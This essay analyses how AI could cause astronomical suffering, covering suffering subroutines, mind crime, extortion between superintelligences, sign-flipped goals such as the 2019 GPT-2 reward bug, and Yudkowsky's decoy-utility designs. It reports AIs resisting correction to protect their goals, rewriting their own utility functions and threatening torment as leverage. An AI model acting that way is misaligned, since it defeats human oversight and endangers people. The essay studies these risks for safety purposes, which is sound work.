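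In their model, continued correction works only if the AI changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't resist changes to its goal. An intelligence explosion could make the AI act too fast, and goal-content integrity gives it a reason to resist. An AI's willingness to accept correction might also be a case of suboptimality alignment. It might cooperate for years only because it hadn't yet worked out that a new goal would stop it from achieving its present one.

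## How arbitrary goals could lead to astronomical suffering

A universe full of paperclips would be worthless to us but need not contain any suffering, and I. J. Good argued that a world full of misery would be worse. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a risk of severe suffering "on an astronomical scale", vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. They argue that s-risks are comparable to extinction in severity and probability.

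If the orthogonality thesis is true, high intelligence alone wouldn't stop an AI from causing astronomical suffering. But the thesis doesn't imply that any AI would have a reason to cause it, so anyone who fears s-risks has to explain how such suffering might come about.

### Severity and scale

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom sorted risks by scope, meaning how many people are at risk, and intensity, meaning how bad the outcome would be for each of them. Sotala and Gloor use a version of his grid with a "hellish" column:

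| Scope | Endurable | Terminal | Hellish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | Death | Long torture, then death |
| Global | A thinner ozone layer | Extinction | A hell that includes everyone |

Bostrom included a "hellish" column in a 2013 chart but gave no concrete examples of what belonged there. Sotala and Gloor think some outcomes do belong there, because people already judge some conditions to be worse than death. In one survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most said that incontinence, needing a feeding tube to live, and being unable to get out of bed would each be worse than death. These answers are predictions and may be wrong, but some people do choose to die where euthanasia is legal.

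An s-risk doesn't have to make everyone miserable. Sotala and Gloor describe three kinds of outcome:

- In an astronomical suffering outcome, a fraction of the population suffers terribly at some time, and the population is so large that this suffering exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history.
- In a net suffering outcome, people with mostly miserable lives outnumber people with mostly happy ones at some time.
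- In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, the miserable outnumber the happy among everyone who will ever live.

One future can fit several of these descriptions. The table shows three invented futures in which the miserable lives are hellish. The numbers of lives are in quadrillions (millions of billions).

| Early period | Later period | Kind of outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 miserable, 99 happy | 1 miserable, 99 happy | Astronomical |
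| 60 miserable, 40 happy | 10 miserable, 190 happy | Astronomical and net |
| 60 miserable, 40 happy | 150 miserable, 50 happy | All three |

The two net categories are based on the number of lives affected, regardless of how bad each one is. A world in which most people were rather gloomy would count as a net suffering outcome, even though their suffering would be mild.

Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds running on computers, and another estimate that humanity could eventually colonise tens of millions of galaxies. One billionth of the minds around one star would be 10^16, about 100,000 times the roughly 10^11 humans ever born. This comparison leaves out animals, whose suffering also counts under the definition of an s-risk. People slaughtered about 68 billion animals for food in 2012, and at that rate it would take nearly 150,000 years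 to slaughter 10^16. Wild animals are far more numerous than farmed ones, so the amount of suffering an s-risk would have to exceed depends heavily on which animals can suffer.

### Suffering as a by-product

Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sorts s-risks by their causes. An incidental s-risk is a side effect of efforts to achieve something else. An agential s-risk comes from someone who intends the harm. A natural s-risk can arise without any powerful agent, for example if animals on many planets were starving or dying of disease. Baumann worries least about natural s-risks, since we have found no sign of life elsewhere. If people or machines spread wildlife to other planets, he would call the resulting suffering incidental.

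His example of incidental suffering is factory farming. Farmers keep animals in miserable conditions because this is the cheapest way to meet the demand for meat, not because they want the animals to suffer. (He considers factory farming itself too small in scale to be an s-risk.) An AI could cause incidental suffering with almost any goal, as long as suffering was useful and the goal gave the AI no reason to avoid it. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent s-risks, argues that such an AI would create suffering minds for even the slightest benefit.

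One way this could happen is through suffering subroutines, which are parts of a larger system that can suffer while they do their jobs. Suppose a paperclip maximizer sends a trillion mining robots to the asteroids. The robots need to avoid damage and keep working, and pain seems to make animals do both. Sotala and Gloor suggest that pain may be the simplest solution, since evolution produced it. The robots might not feel any pleasure to make up for the pain. On one psychological theory, negative emotions prompt specific reactions such as flight, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build skills and resources for later. If the AI supplied everything its robots needed, it might have little reason to give them positive emotions, even though fear could still be useful.

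However, an efficient optimiser may have no use for pain either. Evolution could only modify existing animals, but an engineer can give a robot a damage sensor and a rule for responding to it. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed minds motivated by differences between degrees of bliss. If designs without suffering work just as well, an indifferent AI has no reason to prefer robots that suffer. But if robots that suffer are 1% more productive, it will build them, whereas an AI that cared even slightly about suffering might give up the 1%. Nobody knows which design would be more productive, and the answer may vary by job.

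An AI might also simulate people or animals in enough detail that the simulations were conscious, and then mistreat or delete them. Bostrom calls this mind crime. A paperclip maximizer that expected people to resist it could put copies of a general through a million simulated invasions to predict what she would do. It might also simulate the evolution of life on Earth to estimate how often intelligent rivals arise elsewhere, which would repeat hundreds of millions of years of animals being eaten alive. It would have no reason to spare the simulated animals, particularly if doing so made the results less accurate.

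Here too, the AI might find a method that needs less computing power. Insurers predict how many customers will die next year, and good poker players anticipate their opponents' moves, without simulating anyone's body or brain. Mind crime would occur only if a rough model couldn't answer the AI's questions well enough and the AI thought the extra accuracy was worth the computing power.

Both subroutines and simulations could suffer only if programs can be conscious. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, claims that simulated beings would genuinely suffer, which assumes they are sentient. Sotala and Gloor call the requirements for consciousness and suffering an unresolved problem. If very simple algorithms can suffer, an indifferent AI could easily create huge numbers of them by accident. If suffering requires a specific kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger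 has proposed, the AI might create few or no programs that suffer.

If no program can suffer, s-risks are smaller but still exist. Biological victims need food and somewhere to live, so a star could support far fewer of them than 10^25. Someone who thinks there is only a 1% chance that programs can suffer could argue that 1% of 10^16 is still 10^14, a thousand times the number of people ever born. But with stakes this large, the same reasoning would make almost any doubt look unimportant, so many people distrust it.

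A superintelligence could cause incidental suffering even if it cared about suffering. Bostrom also estimates that 10^14 potential lives are lost for every second that space colonisation is delayed. Sotala and Gloor imagine a superintelligence that wants to maximise happiness minus suffering and takes this figure literally. If designing colonisation robots that don't suffer took a week longer than designing ones that do, about 6 × 10^19 potential lives would be lost, so the superintelligence might send the robots that suffer.

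Competition could have similar effects without any single AI in charge. Bostrom imagined a world in which most minds are digital copies of human brains that work all the time. If anxious or unhappy workers turned out to be more productive, employers who used them would drive out employers who didn't. The economist Robin Hanson expects digital workers to be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor point out that his argument depends on happiness being profitable.

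### Threats and conflict

Some agents might cause suffering on purpose without wanting it for its own sake. Suppose a paperclip maximizer shares the galaxy with an AI that wants to prevent suffering. The maximizer could threaten to create 10^16 tormented minds unless the other AI gives it some stars. The threat would work only against an agent that cares about suffering, which another paperclip maximizer would not.

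Suppose the stars would yield 10 million paperclips, and carrying out the threat would use up resources that could have made 1 million. If the paperclip maximizer can commit itself in advance to carrying out the threat, it gains on average by making the threat as long as the rival has more than a one in eleven chance of giving in. If that chance were one in ten, it would still make the threat, and nine times out of ten it would carry out the torment. The rival could protect itself by becoming an agent that never gives in to threats, but only if the paperclip maximizer knew this before committing itself.

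Both sides would then be worse off than if they had made a deal. Even superintelligences that foresaw this might fail to make one, because the well-studied causes of war between rational human opponents would apply to AIs too, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*. For example, each side might bluff about its strength, or be unable to trust the other to keep its word. This explains how conflict between superintelligences is possible, but not how often it would happen. Conflict also requires at least two powerful agents with opposed goals, so a single AI that gained control early would have nobody nearby to threaten. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, nevertheless considers conflict perhaps the most prominent risk factor for s-risks.

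Recent research has tried to make such conflicts less harmful. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, the group is drafting proposals to persuade AI companies to have their systems use "safe Pareto improvements". These are changes to how agents bargain that leave each side at least as well off, however the bargaining would otherwise have gone. For example, the two AIs might agree that the paperclip maximizer will replace any threat of torture with a threat to destroy a worthless statue, and that the compassionate AI will respond exactly as it would have to the original threat. The paperclip maximizer loses no bargaining power, and if the bargaining fails, it destroys a statue instead of torturing anyone. The group is also studying why AIs might not adopt such agreements by default, and has found that some attempts to promote them could undermine them.

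Training might also produce spiteful AIs, which want others to do badly. The Center on Long-Term Risk has investigated whether training on constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, makes models spiteful in general. If two players divide ten points, an agent that wants seven for itself and an agent that wants its opponent to get only three will play identically, so a developer can't tell from the score which one training produced. The group had not published its results by the time of the review.

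### Cruel people with obedient machines

If means-ends reasoning can serve any goal, it can serve a cruel person's goals. Today's models refuse many cruel requests, but someone who controlled a model's training could train it to obey. That model would be aligned with its owner, which is one reason the Center on Long-Term Risk doesn't think solving alignment would be enough to prevent s-risks.

Sadists are rare, but they may be more common among the powerful. The guide cites psychological research in which sadism, psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism tended to occur in the same people, so people who enjoy hurting others may also be unusually manipulative and eager for power. More ordinary motives could also lead to astronomical suffering. Many people think criminals deserve to suffer, and a government with the technology to keep a prisoner alive could make a sentence last thousands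 of years.

Sotala and Gloor consider what would happen if the makers of the first superintelligence told it to give every living person a planet or galaxy, with no rules about what went on there. If one person in a million used theirs to torture others, there would be about 8,000 such places. They also imagine games with conscious characters. Players of today's games often kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents, so if such opponents could suffer, the victims might far outnumber the players. Baumann classifies suffering caused for entertainment as incidental, since the players want the fun and may not care whether the characters feel anything.

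A single ruler could do more harm than many private sadists. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) considers a dictator with a permanently stable worldwide regime and argues that the resulting society could be anything from maximally bad to maximally good, depending on what the dictator wanted. Even if learning what is morally valuable would certainly change his motives, he could choose never to learn it, much as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. An AI that could enforce his orders forever would make this danger more serious, since past dictators all eventually died or lost power.

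### A narrow target with several routes to it

Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering. An AI that maximizes paperclips, digits of pi or counted grains of sand would not value suffering as an end in itself. A goal picked at random is very unlikely to be one whose best outcome is extreme suffering. Anyone who infers from the number of possible goals that AI will probably be bad for us should also infer that it probably won't have suffering as its goal.

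This is a good objection to the idea that a superintelligence would aim at suffering, and the Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that most alignment failures are unlikely to produce such a goal. But it applies only weakly to suffering as a by-product, since an AI that aims at paperclips can still create workers who suffer. The objection also assumes that training produces goals roughly at random, but some models became villainous after training on bad car advice, which suggests otherwise. The Center on Long-Term Risk helped with the original experiments on emergent misalignment and regards malicious personas as especially worrying for s-risks. Still, a model that recommends counterfeiting is far from one that wants astronomical suffering. Trying to give an AI human values and narrowly missing is another way to end up with a goal close to that of causing suffering.

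An s-risk could come about by several routes, so its total probability may be higher than that of any one route. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2016 essay makes this argument and cites evidence that people underestimate such totals. If ten independent routes each had a 1% chance, the chance that at least one would happen would be nearly 10%. But the routes are not independent, because several of them need conscious programs and would all be ruled out if such programs are impossible. If all ten routes depended on exactly the same things, the total would be only 1%.

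Each route also depends on several conditions. For suffering subroutines to cause an s-risk, an indifferent AI must gain control of enormous resources, programs must be able to suffer, and painful designs must work better than painless ones. If each of these had a 30% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be under 3%. All these percentages are invented, and no one has well-founded ones. An s-risk has never happened, so there is no record to estimate from.

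Sotala and Gloor's claim about probability therefore rests on judgement. They list plausible causes and historical precedents, such as the transatlantic slave trade, in which better ships made it possible to enslave nearly 12 million Africans. They also report counterarguments. Ben West, an effective altruist writer, thinks people are generally "not evil, just lazy", so cruelty will end once a kinder method becomes cheaper, as meat grown from cells might become cheaper than meat from factory farms. Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future, imagines civilisations that use some of their resources to produce as much pleasure or suffering as possible. Even a slight bias towards kindness would then produce more pleasure than suffering overall, provided that both take the same resources to produce.

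Shulman's argument is a reason to think net suffering is less likely, but it does little to rule out astronomical suffering. If a civilisation devoted 1% of its resources to pleasure and 0.1% to suffering, there would be ten times as much pleasure as suffering, but the amount of suffering would still be enormous. The 2016 essay reports that some prominent effective altruists expected the future to contain a million times as much happiness as suffering, which it calls far too optimistic. Even if they were right, a star supporting 10^25 minds could have about 10^19 minds' worth of suffering.

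If civilisation spreads through space and digital minds can suffer, astronomical suffering might be quite likely, because it requires only a tiny fraction of minds to suffer. But many people would rate this outcome as much less bad than extinction, since nearly everyone else might be happy. A hell that included everyone would be worse than extinction on almost any view, but it is much harder to argue that one is likely. The Center on Long-Term Risk's later guide says that the worst s-risks "seem much less likely" than human extinction. Sotala and Gloor haven't shown that any one kind of s-risk matches extinction in both severity and probability.

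### Ranking s-risks against extinction

How bad an s-risk is compared with extinction depends partly on whether happiness can make up for suffering. Suppose a future contains 10^35 happy beings and 10^25 unhappy ones, an example from the 2016 essay. Classical utilitarians, who want to maximize happiness minus suffering, would be delighted with this future. If a happy life is as good as an unhappy life is bad, they wouldn't accept even a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction to prevent all the unhappy lives, because the expected loss would be 10^26 happy lives. They would prefer extinction only to a future in which suffering outweighed happiness overall.

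People with suffering-focused views give more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. Some think no amount of happiness can make up for torture. Others think it matters more to help existing people than to create new happy ones, and that nobody is worse off if the 10^35 happy beings never exist. Some Buddhists and Epicureans regard happiness as the absence of suffering, so they would see nothing missing from an empty universe. On all these views, the 10^25 unhappy beings matter far more than classical utilitarians think, and preventing them could take priority over preventing extinction, though the deaths of people now alive might still be terrible.

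Rights-based views are harder to place. Sotala and Gloor say that such views would condemn s-risks to the extent that people or animals have a right not to suffer needlessly, or a right to autonomy that a mind in inescapable torment couldn't exercise. Killing everyone would violate rights too. But people who never come into existence presumably have no rights to violate, so someone with this view might object only to the killings, not to the loss of future generations.

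Knutsson reaches a similar ranking by asking when it is acceptable to put others at risk. We may drive fast to get an injured man to hospital, although this slightly endangers pedestrians, but it would be wrong to endanger them just to give someone a more intense pleasure. Knutsson thinks that colonising space to create vast numbers of happy lives is more like the second case. The happy and unhappy futures would contain different individuals, so the victims in the bad future could never have consented to the risk or had a chance at the benefits of the good one. He concludes that we should generally try to prevent extinction only in ways that don't make s-risks more likely.

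Knutsson's argument may imply that having children is wrong, which most people don't believe. Anyone who has a child exposes it, and perhaps its descendants, to a risk of terrible suffering without their consent. Knutsson accepts that not creating people is an exceptionally effective way to protect them. He also doubts that anything has positive value, though he says his analysis doesn't depend on this.

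Bostrom's rule of thumb, "Maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. His definition of existential catastrophe is broad enough to include many s-risks, but Sotala and Gloor complain that in practice people mostly discuss extinction. Forethought objects that the rule ignores how good or bad the future is if we avoid catastrophe. In its example, a world government would remove a 1% risk of extinction but make future civilisation 5% less valuable. If survival without the government is worth 100 and extinction 0, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it, yet a follower of Maxipok would still choose the government. If a sadist might also take control of the government, the expected value with it could be much lower than 95, or even negative.

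These views conflict only when reducing one risk increases the other. Sotala and Gloor recommend looking for measures that reduce at least one risk without increasing the other. People could support such measures whichever risk they rank higher. Preventing wars between powers with advanced technology might be an example.

### Superintelligence as a safeguard

A superintelligence without serious rivals could also prevent s-risks. It could stop sadists from building torture simulations, keep competitive pressures from favoring practices that cause suffering, and perhaps relieve the suffering of wild animals. Extinction would not prevent any suffering that might exist elsewhere. But such a superintelligence would be dangerous if it didn't care about suffering, so its value as a safeguard depends on its goals.

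Sotala and Gloor think it may be much easier to give an AI goals that merely avoid causing astronomical suffering than goals that capture everything people value. They suggest a fallback goal, a simpler and less ambitious aim that takes over if the main one fails certain safety checks. They warn against using the reduction of suffering as the fallback goal, because if other superintelligences existed, they would know exactly what to threaten.

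## Could an almost aligned AI be worse than an indifferent one?

A paperclip maximizer has no interest in minds, so it would create suffering only where suffering helped it make paperclips. An AI with something close to human values might want to fill space with living minds. A small mistake about what is good for those minds could then make an astronomical number of them suffer. Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to prevent suffering, makes this argument in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. He uses the phrase "near miss" for an AI whose goals fall just short of the intended ones. (In accident reports the phrase means nearly the opposite, a disaster that almost happened but didn't.)

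Tomasik thinks ordinary life contains similar cases. In 2016 an aide to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's IT staff about an email that appeared to come from Google. One of them replied that it was "legitimate", but later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". His mistake helped hackers get into Podesta's account, whereas a reply of random letters would have done no harm. Some Buddhists buy captive birds to release them, and hunters trap more birds to meet this demand, which would not exist if nobody cared about birds.

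### SignFlip and MisconfiguredMinds

In the case Tomasik calls SignFlip, an AI contains a perfect representation of humanity's utility function, V, but an error makes it maximize −V. Suppose V gives paradise a score of 100, a universe of paperclips 0 and universal torment −100. Under −V, torment scores 100, so the AI brings it about. A cosmic ray could cause the error by changing one bit in the computer's memory, or a programmer could leave out a minus sign. Engineers can guard against the first with memory that corrects its own errors, and against the second by having separate teams write the function and compare results.

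In MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures. Its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates minds with severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia.

SignFlip is far worse because the AI looks for the arrangement of matter that people would hate most. In MisconfiguredMinds, the suffering is a side effect, so the same amount of matter contains much less of it. But SignFlip is also less realistic, because the AI would have to represent human values almost perfectly and then apply them exactly backwards. In MisconfiguredMinds, the AI only has to misunderstand a difficult concept, though people would also have to ask for minds on a cosmic scale. The AI might learn from the minds that they were miserable, but it would have no reason to change them if its goal was to create minds that fitted its mistaken idea of happiness.

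A commenter on *Mediocre AI safety as existential risk* asked for a more realistic example than either of these. Training GPT-4o on bad car advice could bring out a "toxic persona", which may be the closest parallel in trained models. A model that has learned what good behaviour is like may also contain a ready-made persona that behaves in the opposite way.

It is hard to choose values that would be safe in both of Tomasik's cases. Negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering, wouldn't ask for a universe full of minds, so they would avoid MisconfiguredMinds. But SignFlip would be as bad with their utility function as with one that also counted happiness, since both give the lowest score to a universe with as much suffering as possible. If an AI counted only happiness, reversing its goal would make it aim for a universe without happiness, and a universe of paperclips would meet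 that goal. With its original goal, however, the AI would be a likely candidate for MisconfiguredMinds.

Wider moral concern can also make a near miss worse. If campaigners persuaded everyone that insects matter, the AI in SignFlip would add tormented insects to the universe. In MisconfiguredMinds, concern for cows could have a similar effect. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so a computer might be able to simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed for one human. Someone who thinks a cow's suffering matters a tenth as much as a human's would consider 28 miserable cows 2.8 times as bad as one miserable human.

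### A threshold of one in a million

Tomasik uses a simple calculation to ask whether it would be wise to make an AI care about suffering at all. The calculation sets the greatest possible amount of suffering at 1 and assumes that the future will contain one millionth of that by default. If the AI cares about suffering as intended, it prevents all of it. If the sign of that concern flips, the AI creates the maximum. With a probability p of a sign flip, expected suffering is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, or p. Expected suffering is therefore higher than the default if p is more than one in a million.

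The result depends on suffering having much more room to increase than to decrease. The reverse is true for something people want more of. If the default future contains one millionth of the possible paperclips, someone who likes paperclips loses almost nothing if a paperclip maximizer turns into a minimizer, and could get a million times as many paperclips if the maximizer works.

The threshold depends on the assumed values of the default level of suffering (d), the share of it that a successful AI would prevent (r), and the suffering that a reversed AI would cause, as a share of the maximum (m). For small probabilities, the threshold is roughly r × d / m.

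| Change to the assumptions | Approximate threshold for p |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| A successful AI prevents only half the default suffering | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| A reversed AI reaches only a thousandth of the maximum | 1 in 1,000 |
| The default is a ten-thousandth of the maximum | 1 in 10,000 |

Tomasik's figure of one millionth is only an illustration, and it could easily be too low. A 1% chance of a future with 1% of the possible suffering would by itself raise the default to one ten-thousandth. A reversed AI might also cause much less than the maximum suffering, since it would need an accurate idea of what people find worst.

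Another assumption is that leaving out concern for suffering would avoid the danger. But an AI that valued people's health, freedom and friendships, with no separate concern for suffering, would still make people sick, imprisoned and lonely if its goal were reversed. The comparison should therefore count only the extra suffering that comes from adding the concern. The calculation also gives no weight to happiness, so it would not persuade someone who thought a successful AI could create an enormous amount of good.

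Tomasik doesn't draw a firm conclusion from the calculation. He suspects that concern for suffering does a lot of good among people who can study these problems, and that wider concern helps by producing more such people. He is less sure that anyone should try to write that concern explicitly into an AI.

### A reversed reward at OpenAI

Something like SignFlip happened at OpenAI in 2019, on a small scale. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) describe how they trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive tone. Human labellers compared possible continuations, and the researchers trained a second network to predict which ones people would prefer. They used its prediction as the reward, r. Training a model on reward alone can lead it to produce gibberish, so they trained it to maximize r minus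 a penalty for departing from the original GPT-2, whose writing was fairly natural.

A bug introduced while reorganising the code reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. Judging by the model's behaviour, the two changes trained it to maximize −r minus the penalty. The table uses invented scores to show why this mattered.

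| Text | r | Penalty | As intended: r − penalty | All reversed: −r + penalty | With the bug: −r − penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful sentence | 3 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| Obscene sentence | −5 | 1 | −6 | 6 | 4 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 20 | −20 | 20 | −20 |

The bug trained the model to write whatever the labellers would rate lowest, but still in natural English. If it had reversed everything, the model would have produced gibberish. The labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the passage it had to continue. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested copying the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which a worker can pull to stop the production line, so that any labeller could halt a training run that was going wrong.

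The incident shows that a small programming error can reverse a system's aims while leaving its skills intact. It also shows how a description of bad behaviour, written so that the model would avoid it, can instead guide a reversed model towards that behaviour.

It is much weaker evidence about a superintelligence. Ziegler and colleagues called the output "maximally bad", but it was bad only by the labellers' ratings. GPT-2 had no representation of the worst possible future and no way to bring one about. The error was also obvious to anyone who read the text. The same project produced a more ordinary mistake. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) explains that labellers told to check summaries for accuracy preferred sentences copied from the original, so the model learned to copy. This goal was also slightly wrong, and it led to dull summaries.

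In *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, an online discussion prompted by the incident, one participant argued that the chance of disaster was close to zero because nearly everything about an AI would have to be perfect except for one bit. Another considered an AI trained from scratch on the opposite of the intended goal. He put the chance that it would kill everyone before anybody noticed at under one in a million, because in his experience such systems usually fail to learn anything, and people can switch off a weak system that is behaving badly. A third participant lowered an initial estimate of about one in 3,000 to about one in 30,000.

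These guesses fall on both sides of Tomasik's threshold, so we can't use them to tell whether his argument succeeds. They also concern slightly different events, since an AI could kill everyone without creating maximum suffering.

The reassurance also depends on the AI starting with no knowledge. The participant who gave the lowest estimate accepted that a sign error would be more plausible if developers gave a goal to an AI that was already very capable, though he doubted that they would build AI this way. GPT-2 was somewhere in between, because it had learned to write before the researchers gave it a reward. Developers now apply rewards to models that know far more, including how to deceive people, so a reversed model might not go through a harmless stage first. But developers also test their models extensively now, and a complete reversal is one of the easier faults to spot. A mistake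 that took effect after the tests, such as during an update to the data a deployed system was still learning from, would be harder to catch.

### Keeping away from fates worse than death

To avoid such errors, Yudkowsky (2017) proposes in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* that an AI's design should be far from any design that would create a hyperexistential risk. This is a risk of an outcome worse than everyone dying quickly and paperclips filling the universe. An AI that maximizes V breaks this rule because a single minus sign separates it from one that maximizes −V. An AI that represents V also represents the worst outcome under V, so anyone who wants to extort something from it can learn what to threaten.

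One apparent remedy is to give the AI a decoy. Its utility function becomes U = V + W, where W makes a piece of paper with a certain meaningless string of characters on it the worst thing in the world. Suppose V still assigns −100 to universal torment, and W assigns −1,000 to a universe full of such papers. If an error reverses the sign of U, torment scores 100 and the papers score 1,000. The AI would then fill the universe with the papers, which would kill us but not torment anyone. An extortionist would likewise threaten to print the papers rather than to torment people.

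Yudkowsky explains that this wouldn't work, because an AI that can modify itself would remove W. Nobody would make those papers if the AI's utility function didn't single them out, so the AI could make them less likely by building a successor without W. By its present goals this would be an improvement, even with the loss of protection against torment. The decoy works only if the AI rates the papers as worse than torment, so it would accept some extra risk of torment to avoid an equal risk of the papers. Goal-content integrity usually gives an agent a reason to keep its final goals, but this AI's final goal gives it a reason to delete part of that goal.

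He suggests a patch in which W penalizes an event that nobody cares about but that would otherwise happen at least once. The AI would then have a reason to keep W, because a successor without it wouldn't prevent the event. But the designers would have to choose the weights carefully, or the AI would spend all its effort preventing the event and neglect V. A decoy wouldn't help if the error reversed only V, because the AI would then maximize −V + W and create torment while avoiding the papers.

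Multiplying might work better than adding. Suppose V runs from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, and X is a switch that the AI can easily set to 1 or −1. An AI that maximizes X × V sets the switch to 1 and makes V as high as it can. If an error makes it minimize X × V, it sets the switch to −1 and still makes V as high as it can. This protects against a reversed sign on the product, but not against a mistake in V itself. If a programmer scored torment 1 and paradise 0, the AI would create torment.

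Yudkowsky prefers never to give an early AI a full representation of human values, and above all to leave out what people consider worse than death. The AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid any large effects on the world that its operators had not approved. If an error reversed its goal, it might still destroy us, but its goal would not contain the information needed to find a worse outcome.

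He compares the ordinary danger to a calculator that correctly outputs 34 for 17 + 17. A small change would make it output −34, and we try to prevent that change. He thinks we may have to accept being similarly close to extinction, because any AI powerful enough to save the world could destroy it if somebody removed its limits. Fates worse than death are a much narrower range of outcomes than extinction, so designers can keep much further away from them.

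The proposal rules out telling an early AI to learn everything that people value. A commenter on the Arbital copy of the article couldn't see how an AI could learn what we value without also learning what we disvalue, since value is mostly comparative. To learn whether someone values a cheeseburger, the AI has to compare having one with not having one, and to learn whether they value freedom from pain, it has to consider pain. The commenter asked whether the AI would be forbidden to store half of what it learned, or whether the problem was still unsolved.

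Yudkowsky's partial answer is that people could label examples for the AI, using "bad" for both death and everything worse than death. A reversed AI would then seek out bad outcomes but would have no reason to prefer torture to a quick extinction. He warns that the AI might still work out the difference in some way that affected its goal. Another commenter on Arbital noticed a drawback of the shared label. An AI forced to choose between extinction and a fate worse than death wouldn't care which it got, and it wouldn't help a dying patient who begged for an end to the pain.

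The proposal would also be hard to apply to language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about what people dread. That knowledge alone needn't be dangerous, since a paperclip maximizer could have it and use it only to make paperclips. But GPT-2's labellers put some of it into the reward when they gave low ratings to the text they were told was worst. In a joint post, Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers at DeepMind and MIRI, urge the field to work more on designs that don't model human values. They acknowledge that this looks difficult, and a company that gave up systems that model human values might fall behind competitors that kept them.

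### Accurate alignment with flawed values

An AI that matches its makers' values perfectly could still cause vast suffering if those values are bad. jonleighton and david-veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, distinguish this risk from human misuse of AI and from misaligned AI, and argue that people who work on AI safety have overlooked it. They write that aligning AI with our present values "would not amount to genuine moral alignment" and could lock in our moral blind spots.

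Their examples include an AI that expands factory farming, one that spreads wild animals and their suffering, and one that improves some other measure of success while suffering gets worse. Suppose an AI faithfully gives people cheap meat and cares no more about the animals than most shoppers do. It could do this without any flipped sign in its goal, and its customers might be satisfied. If people settled a thousand planets, and each planet slaughtered as many animals a year as Earth did in 2012, the total would be 68 trillion a year.

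*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) points out that the ancient Greeks might have given powerful AI systems values that we would find unethical. It recommends AI whose goals can change as people recognise their moral mistakes, and which represents many moral views, perhaps as a parliament does. But it warns that letting an AI's goals drift unintentionally would be a serious mistake. Developers would therefore need a way to tell moral progress from drift, and an AI that would accept progress but resist drift.

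jonleighton and david-veldran want developers and governments to give priority to preventing suffering. This would help with an AI that was faithful to careless values, but according to Tomasik's calculation it could make things worse if someone wrote the priority into a utility function that might be reversed. Governments could still follow much of the advice without taking that risk, for example by requiring companies to assess how their systems affect suffering. It is also debatable which values are flawed. Someone who thinks happiness can outweigh suffering need not have a blind spot.

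### How much alignment is safest?

Tomasik compares the risk of a near miss to the Laffer curve, which shows how tax revenue depends on the tax rate. A government collects nothing at a rate of 0%, and in theory nothing at 100%, because nobody would bother to earn taxable income, so revenue peaks somewhere in between. Similarly, if nobody did any alignment research and the result was a paperclip maximizer, there would be almost no risk of a near miss. Perfect research would also remove the risk, so the risk is highest somewhere between no research and perfect research.

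Suppose developers have a probability e of giving an AI values close to human ones and, if they succeed, the same probability of matching human values exactly. Suppose also that e rises with the amount of research. The chance of a near miss is then e × (1 − e), which is 16% when e is 0.2, 25% when e is 0.5 and 9% when e is 0.9. While e is below 0.5, a little more research makes a near miss more likely. Nobody knows the current value of e, and this model ignores differences between kinds of research.

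The safe left-hand end of the curve, where AI is indifferent to us, may not exist for current AI, because language models pick up human concerns from their training text whether or not anyone does alignment research. Abandoning that research might therefore leave us with AIs that have human concerns but get them partly wrong, rather than with paperclip maximizers.

The curve also leaves out every other source of suffering, and each kind of AI has its own.

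| Type of AI | How it could cause astronomical suffering | What might limit the suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to people | Workers, simulations or threats that serve another goal | It may find cheaper methods that involve no suffering |
| Almost aligned | A reversed goal, or supposedly happy minds that suffer | It may share enough of our values to avoid the worst agony |
| Fully aligned with present human values | Farming, spreading wildlife, or punishments that people approve of | People want to prevent suffering that they notice and care about |

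Tomasik doubts that near misses are riskier overall. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might still avoid creating minds that are tortured or eaten alive, while a paperclip maximizer would simulate such things whenever they were useful. Many near misses might also misunderstand what consciousness is, and so create far fewer conscious minds than an aligned AI would. But he thinks SignFlip, or some more realistic case close to it, could be so terrible that near misses are the worst overall even if such a case is very unlikely. He says he doesn't know enough to have a firm opinion.

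The ranking therefore depends mostly on a probability that nobody can estimate well. Tomasik would rather see more research on how to avoid near misses than a general increase or decrease in alignment work. The Center on Long-Term Risk also lists research into AI designs that reduce near-miss risks among the most robust targeted ways to prevent s-risks.
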